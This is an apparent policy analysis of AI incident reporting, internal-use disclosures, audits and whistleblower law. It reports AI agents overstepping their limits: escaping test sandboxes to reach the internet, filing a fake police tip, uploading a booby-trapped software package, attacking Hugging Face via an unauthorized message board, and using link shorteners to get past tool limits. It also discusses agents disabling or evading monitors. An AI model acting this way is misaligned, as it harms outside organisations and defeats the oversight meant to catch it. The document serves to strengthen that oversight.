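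Prompt reports might still have prevented some of the later incidents. All four of Anthropic's breaches happened in tests built by the same partner, with an internet connection that should not have been there. If Anthropic had detected the first one in January, it would have had two to four months to find the fault before the next known breach. TechRadar's figure of 84 days puts the Medicare breach on June 18, three weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed within a week, it would have had two weeks to check what else its agents could reach. One early case would have been enough to justify a search at either company, even without evidence of a trend.

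### Why counts need a measure of exposure

A rising number of reports can mean that agents are misbehaving more often, that companies are running more agents, or that more people are checking. To separate these explanations, an analyst needs to know how much activity the reports cover. One possible measure is the agent-hour, meaning one agent working for one hour.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company reviews a random sample of its agents' work each quarter and finds every incident in the sample.

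| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent-hours run | 2 million | 10 million |
| Agent-hours reviewed | 200,000 | 5 million |
| Incidents found | 4 | 60 |
| Incidents found per million hours run | 2 | 6 |
| Incidents found per million hours reviewed | 20 | 12 |
| Estimated incidents in all hours run | 40 | 120 |

The number of incidents found has risen fifteenfold. The number per hour run has risen threefold, but that rate still depends on both how often the systems misbehave and how thoroughly they are checked. The fairest measure is the number per hour reviewed, which has fallen by 40 percent.

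The public was no safer in the second quarter, despite the lower rate. The agents did five times as much work, so the estimated total tripled, from 40 incidents to 120. An authority watching for a gradual danger needs both figures. The rate shows whether the models are improving, while the total is a better measure of the burden on the public. The total can keep growing even when every new model behaves better than the last.

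The first quarter's rate is also uncertain because it is based on only four incidents. A standard 95 percent interval puts it between about 5 and 51 per million hours, compared with about 9 to 15 for the second quarter, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance.

A reported breach rate depends heavily on the denominator, as Anthropic's figures show. Its July review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of them involved a breach, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later found a fourth breach, which brought the total to seven runs, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious. Measured against all those transcripts, the rate is about one in 69 million. Measured against only the 9.2 million that a first scan for signs of internet access had flagged for closer review, it is about one in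 1.3 million. Because the choice of denominator can change the rate by a factor of almost 3,000, a reporting law should specify the measure of exposure and keep it the same from year to year.

Even a good rate can hide a change in severity. A quarter with ten improper web searches is better than one with five attacks on hospitals. Developers could report separate rates for a few levels of severity, as long as they do not redefine the levels to make bad results look better.

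### GovAI's seven recommendations

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (GovAI, September 2026), Zaheed Kara proposes ways to fix the current rules. He notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government testers, AI companies and victims, even though several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

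The brief recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable attribution of agents' actions;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbors that encourage candid, early reporting;
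7. make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they have done so, and see that the industry shares the lessons.

Near misses matter because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. The booby-trapped software package that Mythos 5 uploaded to a public registry was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry's own security removed it. If the registry had removed it within a few minutes, perhaps nobody would have run it, but the failure at Anthropic would have been the same. An authority that receives reports only of harmful incidents would not learn about such a failure until one happened to cause harm.

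Agent attribution is the ability to trace an action on someone else's computer to the agent that took it and the company running that agent. A developer might make its agents identify themselves to the websites they visit, or use a fixed set of network addresses that outsiders can look up. Philadelphia's police could then have asked Anthropic about the tip in July. Such identifiers do little against an agent that hides its identity, so investigators also need records that the agent cannot alter. TechRadar's contributor advises organizations to keep their own logs where an agent cannot access them and to treat the agent's account of events as an unverified claim.

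How far back anyone can look for incidents depends on how long developers keep their records. Anthropic found a January breach in August because it still had the transcripts. If it had deleted transcripts after 90 days, it would have had none from before April 24 when it began its search on July 23. Keeping everything is expensive, and transcripts can contain private information. A law could require developers to keep full records of tests involving dangerous capabilities for a year or two, but only samples or summaries of ordinary use.

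A safe harbor protects a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. Kolt and colleagues proposed one in 2024 because companies are reluctant to disclose information that may increase their legal risk.

### Self-incrimination and too many reports

The most serious objection to detailed reports is that companies fear incriminating themselves. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would interest a plaintiff or prosecutor. California's Attorney General may pass incident reports to other parts of government and is also the official who can sue under SB 53. Exempting the reports from public records requests keeps them from competitors and journalists but not from the Attorney General, so a careful lawyer may advise a company to write very little in them.

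Under a broad safe harbor, a company could file a vague notice after a serious breach and claim immunity from lawsuits by the people it had injured. A narrower version might prevent regulators from using a prompt, honest report to penalize the company, while letting victims sue over the harm and prove their case with other evidence. It could exclude anyone who concealed an incident or failed to fix a fault they had already reported. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because nobody yet knows how much protection AI companies would need to report more frankly.

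Adding near misses would also make important reports more likely to be overlooked among trivial ones. Several Claude models, for example, used link-shortening services to get around length limits on a tool for fetching web pages. A developer could report such acts as a quarterly count, with the number of agent-hours reviewed and a description of one or two typical cases. It could reserve full reports for actions that affected an outside organization, disabled monitoring or came close to doing serious damage.

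Companies that search harder for incidents will also appear worse. Anthropic published several embarrassing cases because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, and a competitor that searched none would have had no incidents to report. If regulators or customers punished high counts, they would discourage the searches. Publishing the amount of activity reviewed would help readers distinguish a company that found no incidents in 5 million hours from one that reviewed nothing.

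Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, find a similar weakness in New York's new law. They argue that it gives some actors reasons to avoid reporting, and that transparency will be unreliable while there are no standards for AI incidents. They also want reporting to cover companies that deploy models, not just those that develop them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer often cannot see what happens to it afterwards. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. Many small incidents with downloaded models might never appear in a frontier developer's reports, even if the developer is honest.

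### Federal steps since October

President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. On October 9, the day Anthropic published its account of the lesser cases, the task force said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm. It called this process "not optional", but PJ Media noted that it named no penalty for companies that failed to report.

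NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes the task force as saying that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. "Immediately" would presumably have meant well before October 9, but a company cannot plan to report immediately without knowing what counts as an incident or when the time to report begins.

The task force began to fill that gap at its first formal meeting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, got the job of working out how AI labs should tell the government about breaches, hacks and other incidents, Hoefer reports. Scott Kupor, another task force leader, said the government was considering how to verify safety claims independently, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

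On October 16 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Companies should limit what each agent can reach and plant canaries (decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them). They should keep the models and test environments needed for an investigation, and check that the controls work before restarting. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and tell the public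 as early as feasible where appropriate.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance's definition of a control incident treats an agent's action as instructed even if the agent was following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, so the action would not be the primary cause of a control incident. This keeps such attacks separate in the statistics from cases where an agent acts without instructions. But the victim suffers the same damage either way, and investigators may need weeks to learn which happened, so the first notice should not depend on that finding.

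The practices are the most useful part of the federal response so far because they call for the evidence that California's short form omits. However, they are voluntary, and the agencies wrote them mainly for AI developers. TechRadar's contributor complains that none of the organizations harmed in 2026 was an AI developer. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its main guidance on responding to incidents, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunctions, and to examine how companies should log and share evidence.

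Clayton said on October 17 that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. It has 120 days from its creation, until February 1, 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton also said that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. That responsibility gives companies another reason to want a safe harbor before they describe such a hack in detail.

PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, before the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers to report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering it. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours. Reportable events include attempts to evade oversight, theft of model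 weights and evidence that a model can speed up AI development, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers could file early and add details later.

Moran's list is better suited to early warning than SB 53's, because a theft or an escape from oversight would count as an incident before anyone was hurt. But the bill would cover only models that Commerce had designated as meeting capability thresholds, which brings back the problem of deciding in advance which models are dangerous. The Philadelphia tip came from one of Anthropic's cheaper models, which Commerce might well have left out.

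A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, dated July 23, combines incident reporting with review by independent organizations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who released the original draft with Obernolte, said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If that happens, a weak federal definition of an incident could reduce the number of reports that all three states receive.

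## How can outsiders see inside a company between releases?

An incident report describes one event to officials, usually after it has ended. But companies use their own models every day, between incidents and product launches, and outsiders see little of this use.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, notes that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. Arnold and Llerena expect more such cases. They think developers will usually be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, and that the models they run in-house will mostly be more capable than the ones they sell. Developers may also run these models with fewer safeguards, especially when testing how much a model can do. SB 53's public reports come out when a company deploys a model,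 so people who rely on them learn about the most capable systems late.

A model that writes code, runs experiments and analyzes the results can help build its successor, which may then do the same work faster. OpenAI calls this recursive self-improvement and reported early signs of it in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for federal law.

Nobody knows yet whether the automation of AI research will accelerate out of control or stall. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, another 2026 blueprint, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the government should be able to watch the evidence as it comes in. At present, that evidence is held by companies that have reasons to keep it private. Faster research could also bring dangerous abilities in biology or hacking sooner, and could outpace officials' revisions to their rules.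 People tend to oversee less of the research as automation grows, so the longer a government waits to start monitoring, the harder it will be.

### California's confidential summaries

SB 53 already requires large developers to send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and its usual penalty applies if they fail to send one. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not they are public, so the ban should cover the summaries. But the law doesn't set any minimum content for them.

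The California Legislature gave Cal OES few instructions for handling the summaries. The clauses on reviewing, forwarding and summing up incident reports do not mention the summaries. Cal OES must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and the public cannot request the summaries.

Suppose a developer sent Cal OES a summary in March saying that its internal agents had begun to evade monitoring. Cal OES could apparently leave the summary unread without breaking the law. An official who read it and wanted to share it with a federal expert might argue that the expert had a specific need to know. But a cautious lawyer would probably advise against sending it, because the forwarding clause lists incident reports and whistleblower reports but not summaries.

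### Does a company that assesses less report less?

The word "any" means the duty depends on how much a company chooses to assess. One company might examine its internal agents every month and send three summaries a quarter, including one about agents that had disabled a monitor. If another made only one assessment each January, the state would hear nothing from it for the other three quarters and could not tell whether it had found no danger or had not looked.

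The company's own framework, which SB 53 makes binding, offers some protection. If the second company had promised an assessment before each new model went into wide internal use, it would break the law by skipping one.

However, the company writes that promise itself. It can promise assessments "where appropriate", or decide that a model used by 200 of its engineers is not yet in extensive use. It also decides which documents count as assessments, and might exclude an engineer's memo raising concerns, even if that memo contained the most useful information the company had.

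The incentive to assess less may not be very strong, because the summaries are short and confidential, and companies have their own reasons to find out whether their agents are misbehaving. A law could easily weaken it further by requiring at least one assessment of internal use each quarter, with a short list of subjects to cover, and by making a company that had done none say so. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies combine and anonymize their findings, so that companies do not suffer for finding problems.

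### New York's filing dates

New York's law also covers "any assessment", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so it has the same weakness. Its timing rules are stricter. The National Law Review reports that current state guidance requires the summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. A developer that wants a different schedule must agree on it in writing with DIGIT, the new oversight office, whereas in California it only has to tell Cal OES which schedule it has chosen.

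Fixed dates make a missing report easier to notice and let officials compare companies over the same period. But they still allow a long wait. If a developer completes a worrying assessment on January 11, 2027, the summary is not due until April 30, 109 days later.

DIGIT can also make rules, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. That might let it specify what a summary should contain, which Cal OES cannot do.

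### Information before and during training

Officials could learn about a model before it exists. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess risks before and during training where appropriate, and to share with their home governments details too sensitive to publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, works out what they might disclose ahead of a large training run:

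- when training should start and finish, and how much computing power it will use;
- what the training data contains, such as biological sequences;
- how capable the developer expects the model to be, and whether it will approach a risk threshold;
- how staff will watch for unexpected abilities during training;
- where the computers are, who owns them and how the company protects them;
- which internal and outside teams will test the model, and how long they will have.

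Officials can check some of these figures against each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company declares a training run of 10^26 operations. It also says that it will use 100,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and kept busy 40 percent of the time. The total should then be:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

The declared figure is about a third of that, so an official would have good reason to ask why. Belfield extends the check to capabilities, which can be roughly predicted from "scaling laws" (observed relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it). A company could still invent a consistent set of false figures, but that is harder, and outsiders can check a few of them. Satellite images, for example, may show a data center's gas turbines.

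Early notice also gives testing institutes time to prepare, and lets officials check later whether outside testers got the weeks the company promised. Reporting should take little extra work, since the company already needs nearly all this information to plan the run. Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection, because a competitor could use the dates and computing power to work out what a new model will cost and when to expect it. Belfield would weigh that harm item by item and give the most sensitive details only to governments. For example, a company might say publicly that its security is adequate, and tell officials which security level it has reached.

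The Commerce Department tried to make some of this compulsory. In September 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI, it proposed requiring companies developing the most powerful models to report regularly. It argued, among other things, that the government could not rely on a model that hostile actors might disable or manipulate, and so needed to know how developers protected their models. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

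The EU has gone further: Belfield notes that the AI Act requires developers to provide similar information, and the European Commission can also ask the provider of a general-purpose model for documents and other information. These requests suit dangers nobody foresaw, because officials can write their questions after they notice something odd. But they have to notice it first, and the Act's duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the EU market. American officials might learn something too, because the Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, according to Arnold and Llerena.

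Advance notice of a training run gives outsiders little information about what happens once the model is in use. No one would have learned from it that agents in a hacking test could reach the internet.

### ARI's quarterly filings

ARI's blueprint focuses on that later period, especially on automated research. It would cover companies that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the second test is based on spending, it would include a rich start-up with no revenue, which SB 53's heavier duties would not cover.

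ARI borrows its timetable from American securities law. Public companies file a financial report every quarter and disclose important events within days. Under the blueprint, AI developers would likewise report each quarter on how far they had automated their research. They would also have to report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

"Material change" is an event threshold, and companies would no doubt argue about it, but the quarterly report would be due anyway.

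ARI wants the filings to be based on measures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the models had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also report what share of the AI's output a human had examined.

The two measures are most useful together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's agents make 10,000 changes to its research code in one quarter and people check half of them. In the same quarter a year later, the agents make 100,000 changes and people check 10 percent. The number of unchecked changes has risen from 5,000 to 90,000, even though the reviewers are checking twice as many changes as before and may feel more careful than ever.

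Reviews can be superficial even when the checking rate is high. ARI would therefore test whether oversight is meaningful by asking whether people can intervene before the company uses the AI's work, have enough time and information to judge it, and have real control over autonomous decisions. These are harder to measure than computing power, and a company could more easily give flattering answers about them.

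The filings would be confidential, except for public summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight. Officials would publish combined figures for the industry and could send examiners to look at a company's records. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. Without that protection, a company could be penalized for honestly reporting rapid automation.

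### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI also accepts that tests timed to product launches may not show governments how capabilities change. It proposes that developers share "appropriate" measurements of recursive self-improvement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check those measurements. They would also examine powerful internal deployments, the security of models and how well companies monitor their own systems.

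That would let the government see much more than it does now, but several limits would remain. The periodic assessments would apply only to developers above certain capability thresholds, which someone would have to set. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release but could not block their release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. OpenAI asks companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", so an incident caused entirely by an unreleased model might not count. OpenAI published the proposal about five weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

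Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed the plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan objects that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that a duty to monitor it cannot bind anyone until one exists. CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it measures. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did that first, the state duties could disappear years before the federal ones worked.

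ARI's approach avoids part of the measurement problem, because an official can record what share of a company's computing power runs autonomous research, and notice if it doubles, without a theory of self-improvement. The share is a crude guide to danger, since a company might use the computing power inefficiently, but measuring it the same way every quarter would at least show a trend. Governor Newsom's advisers proposed a similar disclosure for California in November.

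| | What officials would receive | When | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Summaries of any assessments of internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | None required |
| New York, from 2027 | Summaries of any assessments of internal use | Within 30 days of the quarter's end, unless DIGIT agrees otherwise | None required |
| Belfield's list | Plans for a training run, its security and its testing | Before training | Officials compare the figures |
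| ARI's blueprint | Automation of research and human review of it | Quarterly, and within four business days of a material change | Government examiners, perhaps later with private verifiers |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Measurements of self-improvement and assessors' findings | Periodically | Assessors certified by CAISI |

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has begun to publish a figure of this kind voluntarily. Its R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning it directs the work under human supervision. Anthropic reported in September that the share had risen from below 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Reports on each new model might not have shown this increase, because it is a change in how the company works.

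Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. However, a constant error rate would not explain the rise. If the raters always misclassified the same share of human-led work as led by Claude, that share must have been under 1 percent in February, when almost all work was human-led, so it could not produce 26 percent in August. The rise would be more doubtful if the raters or their instructions changed in between. The raters might also overrate Claude's role in borderline cases, where a person and Claude share the lead, and there were probably many more of those by August.

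An outsider could check the figure without repeating the whole exercise. If independent researchers judged who had led each of 400 randomly chosen pieces of work, their estimate would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. They would need access to confidential research, and some of their judgments would be debatable.

The 26 percent also doesn't measure danger, because people might supervise Claude's work closely or barely look at it. Outsiders would learn more from the index if it appeared with ARI's figures, especially the share of the work that a person had examined. Anthropic can also stop publishing the index at any time. OpenAI's blueprint describes early signs of self-improvement but gives no comparable number, so nobody can yet compare the two companies.

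### Auditors and examiners

A company can mislead officials in a quarterly report or overlook something, so most of the fuller designs add an outside check. ARI separates checking whether a company follows its framework from judging whether the framework is good enough. A private auditor could check compliance, but ARI would let only the government judge the framework itself, because that judgment shapes future rules.

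The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois audits, which will take place annually from 2028, as checks on compliance. An auditor checking a promise about internal use can ask for logs and interview staff, which a reader of a published framework cannot do.

California is moving more slowly toward compulsory audits. Legislators cut an audit requirement from SB 53. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The registry of auditors that Newsom approved in September should make compulsory audits easier to introduce later.

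It is hard for an auditor to stay independent when the company it audits is also its customer. ARI proposes sending all fees through a fund run by the regulator, capping the share of an auditor's revenue that could come from one developer, and requiring auditors to rotate. At first, government examiners would carry out all the examinations. Later, the government and an accredited private firm of the developer's choice would each examine the developer. In the last phase, two private firms would examine each developer, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government, and federal staff would still carry out some examinations.

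Khan questions whether the private industry is necessary, since there are only about five frontier companies and a government team could assess them faster and more independently. That seems right for the next few years. ARI expects that officials could maintain the expertise but probably couldn't handle the volume of work as companies and uses multiply.

### Embedded evaluators and testing institutes

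ARI bases its model of supervision on the Federal Reserve, which keeps standing teams to oversee the largest banks. AI companies have offered a voluntary version. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment.

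An evaluator who works inside a company all year could notice changes that a visiting auditor would miss, such as staff approving agents' work more quickly as deadlines approach. But how useful the pledges are will depend largely on the terms of access. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to speak, or whom the company can remove after an awkward question, may be little more independent than an employee. Long familiarity can also make people less critical, which is presumably why ARI would rotate government examiners as well as private ones.

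Government testing institutes are more independent but usually have less continuous access. Leading developers already let CAISI test models before release, and some work with the UK AI Security Institute. New York has created a center at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, to evaluate advanced AI and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers.

A government that wants to see inside a company needs both testers and examiners, because testing a model cannot show how the company uses it. ARI explains that testers might discover that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold and that its developer had done nothing, while examiners might discover that the developer had never run the test.

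### What METR and Redwood could investigate

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders study what had happened. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published their findings on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI had accepted responsibility.

The investigation showed how much outsiders can learn from internal records. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers, which many people had assumed was their aim. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own servers, and a "short and plain statement" to Cal OES would not have had to include it.

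But the investigators worked within agreed limits on dates and scope. Such limits are reasonable, because without them an investigation could take months and expose customers' data or trade secrets. They also restrict what investigators can find. Investigators who examined only the period of the July attack could explain it in great detail without discovering the Medicare intrusion in June.

Arnold and Llerena listed the questions they wanted answered after the attack. Some concern the event itself, such as how hard the test environment was to escape and how long OpenAI took to detect the breach. Others require looking beyond it, such as whether similar incidents had happened before and what the company would change before it resumed testing. These wider questions matter more to anyone worried about a gradual danger, but a company has more reason to exclude them.

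Investigators can reduce the problem by publishing the limits alongside the findings, so that readers do not assume nothing happened in the months no one examined. They could also ask for a random sample of records from outside the agreed dates. An examiner with the kind of legal authority ARI proposes could trace suspicious findings into an earlier period without negotiating a new agreement.

### Secrecy, security and state capacity

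Legislators had good reason to keep the internal-use summaries secret. A good summary might describe exactly how a company's monitoring fails, which would help anyone who wanted to steal or misuse a model. Companies will also write more frankly if competitors can't read the summaries.

Secrecy can also keep a warning from people who could use it. Arnold and Llerena think internal-use assessments may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and find it confusing that some states restrict their own ability to share them. States often lack the expertise and resources to act on such a warning, and the federal government may never receive it. Independent researchers, who contributed much of the early analysis of the Hugging Face attack, would not see it either.

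Officials could protect the details and still let more people use the findings. They could keep companies' filings confidential but publish figures for the whole industry, as in ARI's model. Narayan suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York could start doing this without a new law because DIGIT is already part of the state's Department of Financial Services. Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, so the most sensitive technical details should probably stay with the agency that needs them.

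A state's main problem is hiring people who know when a claim about monitoring is implausible, because they can usually earn far more at the companies they would be checking. The number of documents is more manageable. If five companies each file every quarter, a small team could closely read all 20 filings a year. OpenAI recommends flexible hiring, competitive pay and temporary tours of duty in government for CAISI. The tours would bring in current knowledge, but officials would also be overseeing companies they might soon hope to work for. ARI would restrict such moves, which would make recruitment harder still.

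## Can employees give early warning?

Officials may struggle to hire people who can judge an AI company's safety claims, but the company already employs many such people. Its engineers see test results before anyone summarizes them for a filing. They know which objections managers overruled, and whether a model that passed this year's review would have passed last year's.

Whistleblower laws protect employees who report such information. An employee can speak up at any time, without waiting for a test or an accident. But the protection usually depends on what the employee reports, so these laws contain event thresholds too.

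### Twelve small changes

Suppose an engineer helps run the system that monitors a developer's AI agents for dangerous actions. In one year, her managers relax it twelve times. For example, they raise the score at which it flags an action, drop the second reviewer at weekends, and exempt a trusted team. Each change has a sensible reason, and none breaks the law or would be dangerous by itself.

If each of the twelve changes makes the system 10 percent more likely to miss a dangerous action, together they make it about three times as likely to miss one (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1). A system that missed 5 percent of dangerous actions in January would miss nearly 16 percent by the end of December. The model has not become more capable, no reportable incident has happened, and the published framework may read the same as before. The engineer could be the only person who knows that anything has changed.

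She could easily overlook it too, because she compares each version of the system with the one before and gets used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", after studying how NASA came to accept damaged seals on the space shuttle's boosters before the Challenger disaster. The changes may also come from different teams. If four teams make three each, every team sees its own work raise the risk by a third, and only someone who follows all four knows that the risk has tripled.

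An employee who notices a problem has a lot to lose by reporting it. Anthropic's engineers earn a median of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity, according to self-reported figures in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Employees often can't sell that equity until the company arranges a sale. Someone who joined a company because it seemed more careful than its rivals may also be reluctant to damage it, and may think she can do more good by arguing from inside.

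### How often do insiders expose wrongdoing?

The best evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who first exposed each one. They credited employees with 17 percent of the detections, auditors with 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with 7 percent. The employees they could name had usually suffered for speaking up. In 82 percent of those cases, the employee was out of a job or had significantly different duties afterwards.

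Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

These figures cover only the frauds that somebody found. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how many stay hidden. Andersen's former clients came under much closer scrutiny, which exposed frauds that would otherwise have been missed. The economists concluded that only about a third of frauds are detected in normal times. Combining the two studies suggests that employees expose roughly 6 percent of all frauds, but this is only a rough guide because the samples differ.

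Safeguards that weaken slowly are probably harder to report than fraud. A bookkeeper who finds false invoices knows that someone has broken the law and can copy the invoices as evidence. An engineer at an AI company may have only a suspicion that a dozen decisions, each reasonable on its own, have together weakened the safeguards. However, many people at AI companies are employed to think about catastrophic risk, which may make them more likely to notice the problem.

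### Opinions and hidden facts

Employees of AI companies have spoken out several times, more often to express opinions than to reveal facts. The clearest exception concerned OpenAI's exit agreements. In 2024 the company required departing staff to give up their vested equity unless they promised never to criticize OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts, as the Institute for Law and AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recounts. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. His equity was worth about $1.7 million according to Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, and nearly $2 million according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI backed down, apologized and promised to drop the terms from future contracts.

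In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the employees feared came from legal activity.

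The exit agreements changed quickly because anyone could read them. An outsider had much less to check in the general warning about AI.

The same is true of most public warnings in 2026. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, partly because, he said, the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Employees also signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which, judging by its title, concerned how fast the industry should move. By then, the heads of several AI companies were also calling for a slower pace. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed their calls and called the claim that AI will destroy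 the world a "hoax".

Coxon's resignation added to the pressure on Congress, where senators were discussing a duty of care for AI developers. It also showed the public how seriously some insiders take the danger. An official can't investigate a prediction, but if an employee reports that managers relaxed a monitoring system twelve times, the official can ask for the dates, the reasons, and the results before and after each change.

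No employee is publicly known to have first revealed any of the main AI incidents of 2026. Companies, victims and outside testers revealed them. In several cases, employees had nothing to report because nobody at the company had noticed the incident. Employees may also have made confidential reports that the public will never see.

Another case shows how hard it is to tell whether someone was fired for objecting. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her opposing a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her colleagues can't know who is right, so they may keep quiet to be safe.

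### What California protects

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and may report it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

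SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could cover a handful of safety staff or a large share of the company. The text gives some support to the broad reading. The Act defines a critical safety incident more widely for whistleblowers than for company reports, and includes tampering with model weights that causes only a loss of property. Anyone who works on information security arguably helps to prevent such tampering. Ganz and Koch, two campaigners for stronger protection, argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the state could make up for much of the law's weakness by how it interprets the law.

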